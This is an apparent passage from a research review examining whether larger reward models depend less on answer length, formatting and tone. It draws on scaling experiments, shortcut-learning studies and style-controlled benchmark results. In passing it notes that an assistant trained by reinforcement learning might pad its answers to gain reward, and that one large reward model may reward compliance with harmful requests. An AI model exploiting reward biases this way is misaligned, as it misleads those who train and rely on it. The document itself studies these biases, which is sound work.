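A larger model may detect style cues that a smaller one misses. The illustration assumed that every model detects the cue perfectly, which is reasonable for length but less so for a subtly confident tone. Suppose the small model (k = 0.5) also detects tone with an error variance of 4, and the other numbers stay the same. Its weight on the tone signal is 0.06. A larger model that detects tone exactly and quality fairly well (k = 0.8) gives tone a weight of 0.18, and a model that detects both exactly gives it 0.10. Dependence on a subtle cue could therefore rise with size before it falls.

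In Marty and colleagues' theory, more data can have a similar effect. In a second experiment, they added watermarks that predicted the label very well but came in many patterns, which the network had to memorize. Reliance on the digit's shape peaked at a medium dataset size, and with more data the networks relied on the watermarks instead. A comparable cue in preference data might be the characteristic phrasing of a chatbot that wrote many of the chosen answers.

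A larger model may also inherit stronger preferences from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten leading reward models, built on Meta's and Google's open model families, Llama and Gemma, scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward-model training.

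Christian and colleagues measured that difference by how much more probable one language model made a word than the other did, weighted by the word's average probability. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, Llama favoured "Freedom" and Gemma favoured "Love". The gap grew with the size of either model, with one exception. Part of this growth could arise because larger models concentrate more probability on their most probable answer.

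When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference, and that amount did not close the gap between a Qwen-based model and the other two. These models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger reward models need more data to lose an inherited preference.

Christian and colleagues studied values, and they think RLHF deals with style and tone effectively, but one of their results bears on formatting. When they compared a small Gemma model with a small Llama model, the item that leaned most strongly towards Gemma was the double asterisk that opens bold type, ahead of "Love". Language models evidently have different formatting habits before reward-model training begins. The study didn't test whether their reward models keep those habits.

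Memorization is another concern. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of different sizes on data with a known shortcut, giving extra weight to the minority examples. One task was to identify blond hair in photos of people, using data in which most blond people were women. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the group it classified worst, while networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. On a task with birds and misleading backgrounds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among large ones.

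Sagawa and colleagues explain that a small model can't memorize the exceptions, so putting extra weight on them forces it to learn the true feature. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorize the rest. In simulations, larger models did this only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was at least about as informative as the true feature. When the groups were balanced, larger models did better on the worst group.

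This result is a poor guide to ordinary reward models. Larger size hurt only with the extra weighting, and without it, models of every size did badly on the minority. A 58% majority for longer answers is also close to balanced, whereas the simulations used 90% by default. Memorization also takes repeated training on the same examples, and Christian and colleagues, for instance, trained on their preference data only twice. The result is more worrying for developers who correct a large reward model by giving extra weight to pairs where the shorter answer wins.

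### Shortcuts and size in other language tasks

Several studies of language models outside reward modelling have found that larger models use shortcuts more. Most of these studies concern in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a neutral word or sentence to the end of every example with a particular label. They then added the same word or sentence to test texts with a different label and measured the drop in accuracy. The table gives the drop in percentage points for OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on two sets of film reviews (SST2 and MR) and one of product reviews (CR).

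| | SST2, word | MR, word | CR, word | CR, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.75 | 16.22 | 7.78 | 49.76 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.82 | 13.65 | 3.77 | 58.56 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.51 | 12.54 | 5.39 | 49.19 |
| OPT-13B | 20.63 | 15.57 | 24.39 | 34.58 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but the trend is uneven. With the word trigger, most of the increase came from the largest model, and on MR there was hardly any trend. With the sentence trigger on product reviews, the largest model had the smallest drop. Writing style also worked as a trigger. When the examples with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible, the models used the style to predict that label.

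*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that many studies find larger models no less prone to shortcuts, and several find them more prone. It suggests that larger models are better at learning new rules, including misleading ones, from the examples in a prompt. In Tang and colleagues' main tests, every example with the target label contained the trigger, so the examples supported using the trigger to predict the label.

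That explanation is incomplete. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested six kinds of shortcut and found that larger models were more prone to them even when the prompt contained no examples. The models must have learned those shortcuts in earlier training, which is also where a reward model would learn its own.

Results for text classification are more mixed. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found that large language models were more robust to shortcuts than small ones, though none avoided them completely. Among the large models, greater size did not always help. When writing style was the shortcut in Yelp reviews, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less accurate and less robust than the 7-billion-parameter version. The study suggests that more capable models may pick up subtler features and so become more vulnerable to subtle shortcuts, as in the tone example above.

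None of these experiments trained a model to score answers. A reward model learns from at least thousands of preference pairs, which include many counterexamples, at least for length. The derivation has some direct support under those conditions, because Wang and colleagues found that their reward models became more neutral towards style as they scaled up.

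## A controlled test from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 72B) on the same 15 million preference pairs, using the same training settings. This isolates the effect of parameter count better than comparing released models can. They also tested the models at many points during training, which shows the effect of adding data at a fixed size.

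### Forum votes as labels

The labels come from votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the person who asked can also accept one answer. The team subtracted downvotes from upvotes, counting acceptance as an extra upvote, and paired answers to the same question that had different totals. Longer answers tend to get more votes, though the correlation is weak. Wang and colleagues think this is natural because longer answers usually take more effort and may be better as a result.

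The chosen answer isn't always the longer one. In one training pair, the question is whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. The chosen answer, with four votes, explains in a few sentences that everything with mass has gravity. The rejected answer, with no votes, is several paragraphs long and mostly about how tides slow a planet's rotation.

The team picked StackExchange after a trial with 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. A 7B model trained on StackExchange averaged 72.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 60.9% for Quora and 60.7% for Reddit. The subject of the questions mattered little, since training only on the mathematics site gave similar results on general preference benchmarks. Pairs that differed by one or two votes were also about as useful as pairs that differed by more than ten.

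Wang and colleagues also tried discarding pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. They decided against this for the main runs because a model trained on the filtered pairs would pick up the existing model's preferences. Any style bias in the final models therefore comes from the voters, the underlying language models or the training process.

All three models are based on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open language models. Training took 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs each and used every pair only once, so the memorization that Sagawa and colleagues found in image classifiers is unlikely here. The learning rate warmed up over the first tenth of training and then stayed constant, so a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through) is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained on less data.

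The same settings may still suit some model sizes better than others. The team compared three learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001 only on the 7B model, where they made little difference.

### Correlation with length and Markdown

The team tested the models on StackExchange pairs kept out of training. They computed the phi coefficient between a model's choices and which answer was longer, and another between its choices and which answer had more Markdown. Both coefficients tended to fall as the training data and the model grew. Accuracy rose at the same time, so random guessing can't explain the decline.

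Both coefficients stayed above those for the human labels, which were also positive. Excess reliance on style therefore shrank but didn't disappear. Some of the remaining excess may come from noise in the votes rather than from a shortcut.

Length correlated more strongly than Markdown with both the votes and the models' choices. In a separate analysis of benchmarks based on human or AI preferences, controlling for length alone changed the results more than controlling for Markdown alone.

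Wang and colleagues show the coefficients in a chart but don't give their values in the text. The downward trend is therefore better established than its size, and it's hard to say how much of the initial excess was gone at 72B.

### Learning from the exceptions

The team then split the held-out pairs by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter than the rejected one. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% where the shorter one had won. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose by a similar amount with each doubling of the data.

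The early figures are within two percentage points of those Zhao and colleagues measured for an ordinary 7B reward model. The test sets differ, so this may be a coincidence. It could also mean that many reward models finish training at a stage these models passed after seeing only a small part of their data.

These two accuracies determine excess reliance on length. A model picks the longer answer more often than the voters did only if it makes more mistakes on pairs where the shorter answer won than on pairs where the longer one won. The table assumes that the longer answer wins 59.6% of the time, as in Singhal and colleagues' StackExchange data, and that accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won stays at 82%. The 57% is the measured starting point, and the other two columns are hypothetical.

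| Accuracy where the shorter answer won | 57% | 65% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Share of pairs where the model picks the longer answer | 66% | 63% | 61% |
| Phi for the model | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Phi for the labels | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Excess reliance | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The excess would reach zero at an accuracy of about 73%, when the two kinds of mistake balance. The model would still be wrong on more than a fifth of all pairs, so a reward model can stop relying excessively on length long before it becomes accurate.

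The models must also have been getting better at judging something other than length, because accuracy held steady at 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won. A growing preference for short answers alone would have lowered that accuracy.

A rough calculation separates the two changes. In log odds, an accuracy of 82% is 1.52 and 57% is 0.28. If length gives a fixed bonus that helps on the first group and hurts on the second, the bonus is half the difference, or 0.62, and the evidence from everything else is the average, or 0.90. If accuracy on the second group rose to 70% while the first stayed at 82%, the bonus would drop to 0.33 and the other evidence would rise to 1.18. The bonus is relative to the overall variation in scores, so it could shrink even if extra words added as many points as before.

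Wang and colleagues explain the pattern much as research on shortcut learning does. The models first learn what holds for most of the data, and the exceptions then lead them to learn features that work for both groups. The pattern emerges as training continues, so it is evidence about the effect of more data. The evidence about the effect of model size comes from the phi coefficients and the benchmark tests.

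### Why some benchmarks showed no improvement

Scale generally helped on tests with clear right answers. Three test sets were designed to fool reward models with planted factual errors or well-written answers that missed the point, and loss on these fell with more data at every model size. On six other tests, covering coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, the 1.5B model did not improve at all, the 7B model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 72B model improved on all six.

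Tests based on preferences gave a very different result. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgements from the RMB benchmark. The loss on them quickly levelled off or rose with more training, and the 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

To test whether style was responsible, Wang and colleagues compared the loss with and without style control. The gap changed differently depending on the source of the labels.

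| Source of the labels | Gap as training continues |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Widens |
| GPT-4 judgements | Widens |
| HelpSteer2 expert ratings | Barely changes |
| Coding, science and factual-error tests | Stays the same or narrows |

On the Arena and GPT-4 labels, the gap also widened with model size.

A falling preference for length could produce all of these patterns. Suppose training reduces the bonus that a reward model gives to a longer answer from 0.7 points to 0.2, while the labels in each test set have a fixed bonus for length. Style control adds or subtracts enough to make the model's bonus match the labels' bonus. For small corrections, the loss improves roughly in proportion to the square of the correction. The bonuses below are invented.

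| | Bonus in the labels | Early correction | Later correction | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.01, then 0.36 |
| Expert ratings | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.09, then 0.04 |
| Correctness | 0 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.49, then 0.04 |

Arena voters prefer long answers, so an early model with the same bias needs almost no correction, while the later model, which has lost most of that bias, needs a large one. Without the correction, the later model may look no better than the early one, even if it scores quality more accurately, because its scores no longer match the voters' preference for length.

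Length doesn't make a working program more correct, so on the objective tests the regression mainly removes the model's own bias, which shrinks as training continues. The expert ratings are in between, and the correction stays small throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2 is less sensitive to style because its trained annotators followed detailed guidelines and the dataset's creators checked that the annotators agreed with each other.

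If the gap on Arena had widened because the models were coming to overvalue length, the gap on the objective tests should have widened too, but it did not. HelpSteer2 provides another check because its annotators also rated each answer's verbosity and complexity, and both ratings correlate closely with length. The models became worse at predicting these ratings as training continued, as expected if their scores came to depend less on length.

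Style explains only part of the lack of progress. With style control, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the Arena votes but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's judgements. More training data still brought no improvement on the preference tests, and Wang and colleagues leave this as an open question. In *WorldPM-72B*, the model card for the released model, Qwen's developers suggest that overall preference is an average over many dimensions, with gains on some and losses on others. That would fit the results, but the team controlled for only two of these dimensions, length and Markdown.

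### Choosing the best of 256 answers

Wang and colleagues also had the reward models select answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat assistant, wrote 256 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and in Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model. Different checkpoints of the 7B and 72B reward models then picked their highest-scoring answer to each prompt. On both benchmarks, later checkpoints picked shorter answers on average, and the 72B model picked shorter answers than the 7B model.

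On Arena-Hard, the 72B model's picks were clearly better than the 7B model's, with and without style control. On AlpacaEval, the raw results followed length so closely that it was hard to tell the two models apart, but the 72B model did better under AlpacaEval's length control.

The judges' instructions may explain the difference. Arena-Hard's judge must first write its own answer and then consider whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise. AlpacaEval's judge only has to choose the best answer from a human perspective, and its instructions don't mention conciseness.

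The best point to stop training depended heavily on the benchmark. The 72B model did best on AlpacaEval after 600,000 pairs, or about 4% of the data, when the learning rate was still warming up. On Arena-Hard it kept improving until about 10 million pairs. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval could have concluded that nearly all the training was wasted.

Answer length can affect results on both benchmarks. Arena-Hard's instructions favour concise answers, so the 72B model may have won some comparisons because its picks were shorter. AlpacaEval's length correction is incomplete. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a model whose length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the instructed length changed. Length could therefore still explain some of the 72B model's advantage under length control.

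The larger model picks shorter answers, which is good evidence that length decides fewer of its choices. This doesn't show that the model adds less reward for each extra word, so an assistant trained on its scores with reinforcement learning might still gain as much from padding its answers as it would with a smaller reward model.

### Neutrality or a taste for brevity

The models may also have gone beyond neutrality and learned to prefer short answers. Wang and colleagues describe them as becoming more neutral towards style, but also suggest that they may be improving at conciseness, which puts them at odds with judges who like detail. A model that prefers short answers would score a long answer below an equally good short one, which a neutral model would not do.

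The average length of all 256 candidates would be a useful reference point. As a reward model stopped favouring length, its picks would get shorter until they reached that average. They would fall below it only if shorter answers were better or if the model favoured them for being short. Wang and colleagues discuss how the picks compare across checkpoints and model sizes, but not how they compare with the full set of candidates.

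StackExchange data can teach a preference for shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues balanced their StackExchange pairs by length and trained a reward model on them. An assistant trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than the model it started from and did better in the preference evaluation. The reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, so the shorter answers probably came from other features of good forum posts, which may include a lack of filler, since some readers want a direct answer to a technical question.

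Other reward models do seem to penalize length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models scored longer mathematics answers markedly lower, even though every answer analyzed was the preferred one in its pair. The analysis may overstate the penalty because it averaged over different problems, and harder problems may have both longer solutions and lower scores.

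Several results count against the idea that Wang and colleagues' models generally prefer shorter answers. On forum answers, the models still picked the longer answer more often than the voters did. Their accuracy also held up on pairs where the longer answer had won. On the objective tests, a growing penalty for length would eventually have widened the gap from style control again, but the team saw no such widening.

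The paper on the 72B model also gives two examples from Chatbot Arena in which the voter chose a short, wrong answer over a longer, correct one. One prompt asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The voter preferred a short "proof" of this false claim to a longer answer that disproved it with the counterexample that 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The reward model scored the short answer −1.84 and the long one 0.76.

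In the other example, the user asked for concise code to copy the text of a link. The voter chose a few lines that didn't work. The reward model gave them −0.66 and a much longer working script 1.42. The team selected both examples to illustrate mistakes by voters, so the examples don't show how the model behaves on average, but they do show that it can score a long answer above a short one when the long answer's content is better.

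The evidence therefore suggests that larger models rely less on length when scoring forum answers, but it doesn't establish whether they penalize length in chatbot answers. Comparing scores for the same answer written at different lengths would be a better test. RM-Bench includes such rewrites, but Wang and colleagues used only its original answers because they had their own method for separating style from content.

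### How far the result extends

The experiment covers three sizes from one model family, Qwen2.5. Christian and colleagues found that reward models based on different families can have different values even after the same training, so the trend may be stronger or weaker in other families. The three Qwen2.5 models may also differ in more than parameter count.

The 15 million pairs all come from StackExchange, where moderators remove many replies with little substance and many people can vote on the same answer. The team chose the site because it gave the best results in the trial. The trend might have been weaker on Reddit or Quora, where the team didn't run the full experiment. The dataset is also unusually large. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, yields about 100,000 pairs, less than 1% as many.

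Wang and colleagues controlled only for length and Markdown, and they list emotional and cultural preferences among the factors they could not capture. So even though the correlation with length fell, larger models could still rely more on a subtler cue, such as a confident tone.

### Other scaling runs

Other controlled studies have trained reward models of several sizes, but their main results concern the models' accuracy or the quality of the assistants trained with them. For example, *RM-R1* (2025) covers reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge, based on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models performed better and gained more from the training. These results are averages over three benchmarks, so they don't separate any change in the effect of style from improvements in knowledge and reasoning.

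Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare stories and write a verdict instead of giving a numerical score. The judges learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train story-writing assistants and had the 32-billion-parameter judge rate the results. For an assistant of a given size, larger judges generally led to higher ratings, even when the judge was larger than the assistant.

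This improvement is weak evidence about style, because the judges learned from the same model that rated the assistants. If that model rates a certain style higher, a larger judge may do better by learning that preference more accurately. Raychev and colleagues found signs of this problem when they looked at the stories. In one run, 94% of the stories from the assistant's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. They don't compare the effect of length or format across judge sizes.

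The closest thing to a counterexample comes from machine translation. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied MetricX-24, which predicts the number and severity of errors in a translation. MetricX-24 learns from human ratings of individual translations, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but it also scores text for quality. Its three released sizes, Large, XL and XXL, were trained on the same data.

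To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model rephrase translations and kept pairs that two professional annotators independently judged equal in quality. This left 1,759 pairs, each with a shorter and a longer version. An unbiased reward model should score the shorter version higher about half the time.

| Preference for the shorter translation | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
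| From English into another language | 51.6% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| From another language into English | 49.6% | 50.5% | 51.1% |

The bias did not fall with size in either direction. Each figure is based on roughly 850 to 900 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the small increases could be due to chance. The smallest model was also already close to 50%, so there was little bias left to reduce. Some individual languages had larger preferences than the averages show, but these varied in direction as well as size.

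Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute MetricX's length bias to its training data, where long translations without errors are rare. Retraining the model to predict errors relative to length reduced a different bias, in which adding correct sentences to a correct translation lowers its score. They tested model size on the rephrased pairs and retraining on the lengthened passages, so the two effects can't be compared directly. Their explanation is still compatible with the StackExchange results, where excess reliance fell. If the training data links length to errors, there is no reason to expect a larger model to unlearn the link, whereas the StackExchange pairs contained many counterexamples that a better model could learn from.

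## Whether the size effect survives fine-tuning on annotated preferences

Developers usually fine-tune a reward model on pairs of responses that annotators have labelled for helpfulness, and this step could bring back a preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that preference data contain a slight skew toward longer responses, which RLHF then greatly amplifies.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7B and 72B reward models on three datasets, HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000), and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). For each dataset and model size, they fine-tuned one reward model pretrained on the 15 million StackExchange pairs and one without that pretraining. Each run made at least two passes through the data, and they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

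Among the resulting 12 reward models, comparing 7B with 72B models trained on the same data shows the effect of size, and comparing models of the same size with and without forum pretraining shows the effect of the extra data.

### The style-control gap at 7B and 72B

Three of the test sets contain wrong answers that are easy to mistake for good ones. The wrong answers in RM-Bench's chat questions contain planted factual errors. Chat-Hard, part of the benchmark *RewardBench* (2024), has 456 pairs. Most are trick questions from an earlier test, LLMBar, where the wrong answer may respond well to a slightly different instruction. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) created 8,504 pairs for *OffsetBias* in which the wrong answer has a critical error but a style that judge models tend to rate highly.

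Wang and colleagues report accuracy on each set with and without style control. The style-control gap, which isn't in their tables, is the first figure minus the second, in percentage points. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 without forum pretraining scored 78.3% with style control and 51.9% without it, a gap of 26.4 points. The 72B model scored 81.0% and 77.5%, a gap of 3.5 points.

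| Test set | Fine-tuning data | 7B | 72B | 7B, forum-pretrained | 72B, forum-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat | HelpSteer2 | 26.4 | 3.5 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| RM-Bench Chat | UltraFeedback | 22.9 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| RM-Bench Chat | RLHFlow | 25.2 | 8.5 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Chat-Hard | HelpSteer2 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Chat-Hard | UltraFeedback | 16.0 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| Chat-Hard | RLHFlow | 15.5 | 10.1 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
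| OffsetBias | HelpSteer2 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| OffsetBias | UltraFeedback | 8.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| OffsetBias | RLHFlow | 9.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Average | | 17.6 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 |

On these sets, the regression probably gives length and formatting negative weights, because the wrong answer often has the more attractive style. The gap is then the accuracy a model regains when the regression corrects for style. The gap was smaller at 72B in all nine comparisons without forum pretraining and in eight of nine with it. The exception was OffsetBias after fine-tuning on RLHFlow, where the gap grew by 0.4 points.

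On RM-Bench, without forum pretraining, going from 7B to 72B raised uncorrected accuracy by 13.6 to 25.6 points, depending on the fine-tuning data. Accuracy with style control rose by at most 3.5 points, and did not rise at all for models fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. After the regression corrected for style, the small models were therefore nearly as accurate as the large ones.

Unlike the models in the forum run, these models also saw their training pairs more than once, so they were at greater risk of the memorization that Sagawa and colleagues found in large image classifiers. The smaller gaps at 72B show no sign of memorization, although choosing checkpoints by held-out loss would have limited it.

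### How much better judgement could explain

A model can have a smaller gap without relying less on style. Style control also helps a model with no length bias if length correlates with correctness in the test set, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku's answers in MBPP-Plus, and it helps a weak model more than a strong one. RM-Bench's chat questions may have this problem, since Liu and colleagues report that the original wrong answers average 489 tokens and the right ones 423.

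A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be if the scores and the style features are independent, normally distributed evidence about which answer is right. Suppose style alone would pick the right answer in 78% of pairs. With style control, a style-neutral model with 52% accuracy would then reach about 78%, and one with 77.5% accuracy would reach about 86%. The gap between them would shrink from about 26 points to between 8 and 9, although neither model responds to style.

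The 72B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 had a corrected accuracy of 81%, below the 86% that this calculation predicts. The results below repeat the calculation for the other two datasets, again with the strength of the style clue chosen to match the 7B result.

| Fine-tuning data | Predicted 72B accuracy with style control, if both models are neutral | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 86% | 81% |
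| UltraFeedback | 84% | 80% |
| RLHFlow | 88% | 86% |

Falling reliance on style fits these results better, because it would raise uncorrected accuracy while barely changing corrected accuracy. The evidence is modest, though, because RM-Bench has only 129 chat questions, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of three to four points.

The same calculation comes within 1.5 points of the observed accuracy in all six cases on Chat-Hard and OffsetBias. Better judgement of content could therefore explain most of the narrowing on those two sets.

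Wang and colleagues don't report how often choosing by style alone would give the right answer. For the neutral explanation to hold, that figure would have to be between about 75% and 82%, depending on the test set and the fine-tuning data. If it were only 60% on RM-Bench's chat questions, a neutral 7B model with an accuracy of 52% would gain about 8 points from style control. Most of the 26-point gap would then have to come from a preference for the style of the wrong answers.

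Results from Park and colleagues suggest that smaller judge models are often swayed by misleading features. GPT-3.5 was right on only 31% of LLMBar's trick questions, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 45%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that misleading features drew the judges towards the wrong answers. Length seems to be one of these features, because an 8-billion-parameter judge that the team had fine-tuned on human preferences became less accurate once the wrong answer was more than about twice as long as the right one.

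### Limits of the test sets

Park and colleagues chose the OffsetBias pairs in a way that may exaggerate the advantage of larger models. They discarded pairs that both GPT-3.5 and their 8-billion-parameter judge got right. That judge's training data included UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer, so a small model with similar training is likely to get the remaining pairs wrong. The 7B reward models may do worse on them for this reason alone.

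Chat-Hard has a smaller problem. Of its 456 pairs, 37 come from another benchmark, MT-Bench, and mostly differ in style, for example with a short answer against a long one. *RewardBench* kept the existing labels for these pairs as long as there was some reason for the preference, so style may be part of what makes the preferred answer better.

The regression also fits its weights to the same pairs it is tested on. With four style weights, one score weight and 129 questions, some of the corrected accuracy on RM-Bench may be due to chance. This should inflate the gap at both 7B and 72B, and so affect the gaps themselves more than the difference between them.

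Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so variation between training runs is unknown. The nine comparisons without forum pretraining come from only three pairs of models, each tested on three sets. If the three tests of each pair always agreed, and which model had the smaller gap were random, the larger model would have the smaller gap in all nine comparisons one time in eight.

### Where size helped less

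The other tests give mixed support. On *RewardBench*'s reasoning questions, which cover code and mathematics, the gap without forum pretraining fell from 6.4 to 0.0 points for HelpSteer2, from 9.2 to 0.6 for UltraFeedback and from 1.8 to 1.2 for RLHFlow. These drops agree with the results on misleading answers.

On Chatbot Arena votes, falling reliance on length should instead widen the gap. Without forum pretraining, the gap grew with model size from 1.3 to 2.5 points for HelpSteer2 and from 2.3 to 3.0 for UltraFeedback, but stayed close to half a point for RLHFlow. With forum pretraining, size changed the gap by no more than about 0.2 points for any of the three datasets, so a clear size effect on voters' preferences appears only in models that hadn't seen the forum data.

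Safety questions are the clearest exception. On *RewardBench*'s safety section, the gap fell from 7.8 to 1.9 points for HelpSteer2 but rose from 2.7 to 4.3 for UltraFeedback and from 4.9 to 7.9 for RLHFlow. On RM-Bench's separate set of harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal, the RLHFlow model's uncorrected accuracy fell from 95.8% at 7B to 88.7% at 72B, while its gap grew from 2.8 to 8.1 points.

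Refusals are often shorter than answers that comply, so a stronger preference for length could explain this decline. The larger model may instead have learned to reward compliance, which the regression can't fully separate from length when the two are correlated. The gap on these requests was 8.1 points at 72B with or without forum pretraining.

After fine-tuning on annotated preferences, misleading style reduced accuracy less in larger models than in smaller ones on all three sets designed to fool reward models. Weaker dependence on style probably contributed, but the tables can't cleanly separate its effect from that of better judgement of content. The safety results show that the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of question.

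### What the extra data did

Forum pretraining reduced the gap in all nine comparisons at 7B, from an average of 17.6 points to 10.6. At 72B it reduced the gap in only six, and the average fell from 7.8 to 6.4. Much of the 72B reduction came from the HelpSteer2 model on Chat-Hard, where the gap fell from 15.5 to 7.0 points. The largest increase was on RM-Bench, from 3.5 to 6.2 points, a difference of three or four questions.

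The forum data may have helped the large model less because that model had a smaller gap left to close. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, that fine-tuning may have disrupted the simple features behind the forum-trained models' earlier scores of around 90% on RM-Bench's chat questions and OffsetBias. This would have pulled accuracy towards the level that the annotated data produce on their own. After fine-tuning, even the corrected accuracy of these models on RM-Bench's chat questions was only 79% to 85%, so style can't account for the whole decline.

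Fine-tuning on annotated preferences can make a model harder to fool. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a general chat model, as a judge on 268,000 preference examples, its accuracy on LLMBar's trick questions rose from 45% to 64%. But fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of models that had already learned from millions of forum votes, so whether it helps seems to depend on the starting model.

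More annotated data did not steadily reduce the gap either. These are the averages over the three test sets without forum pretraining.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 20.1 | 8.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 15.9 | 7.0 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 16.8 | 7.8 |

RLHFlow has more than 100 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but at 72B the average gap after fine-tuning on it was less than a point smaller. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so differences in quality could hide a benefit from more data. Fine-tuning the same model on samples of different sizes from one dataset would be a cleaner test.

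Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test with the forum data. They fine-tuned the 72B model from checkpoints trained on 5, 10 and 15 million forum pairs. Most of the benefit had appeared by 5 million, and accuracy on objective questions improved most consistently with further data. They report only style-controlled accuracy for this experiment, so the results don't show whether reliance on style kept falling.

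The fine-tuned models also chose the best of 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. This test can show what forum pretraining did at each size, but it can't isolate the effect of size, because the 7B reward models chose among answers from a 7B assistant and the 72B models among answers from a 72B assistant. The table gives the raw win rate minus the length-controlled win rate. This difference tends to be larger when a reward model picks longer answers.

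| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B, forum-pretrained | 72B | 72B, forum-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| RLHFlow | 7.0 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 10.7 |

At 7B, forum pretraining reduced the difference for two of the three datasets. At 72B it increased the difference for all three, so the forum data evidently didn't make the large models choose answers whose advantage depended less on length.

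Model size generally mattered more than forum pretraining in these experiments. A 72B model without forum pretraining had a smaller style-control gap than a 7B model with it in seven of nine comparisons, and both exceptions involved HelpSteer2, the smallest fine-tuning set. The forum data clearly helped the 7B models on answers designed to mislead, but the evidence that it also helped the 72B models is weak.

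## Style-controlled benchmark results for released models

The fine-tuning experiments compared two sizes from one model family. RM-Bench allows a direct comparison of how style affects dozens of other released reward models, which range from 0.6 billion to 340 billion parameters. Across all these models, size poorly predicts the easy-hard gap, which is how much more accurate a reward model is when style favours the right answer than when it favours the wrong one. When models share their training data, the larger one usually has the smaller gap, but some of that improvement comes from judging content better. Differences in training data can also outweigh differences in size.

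### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

Many earlier benchmarks paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. *RewardBench* was meant to rule out length as a clue by using chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, but the balance varied by subject. According to *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), the better answer was longer in 79.1% of the chat pairs but only 6.5% of the maths pairs, so a model that always picked the shorter answer would get about 93% of the maths pairs right.

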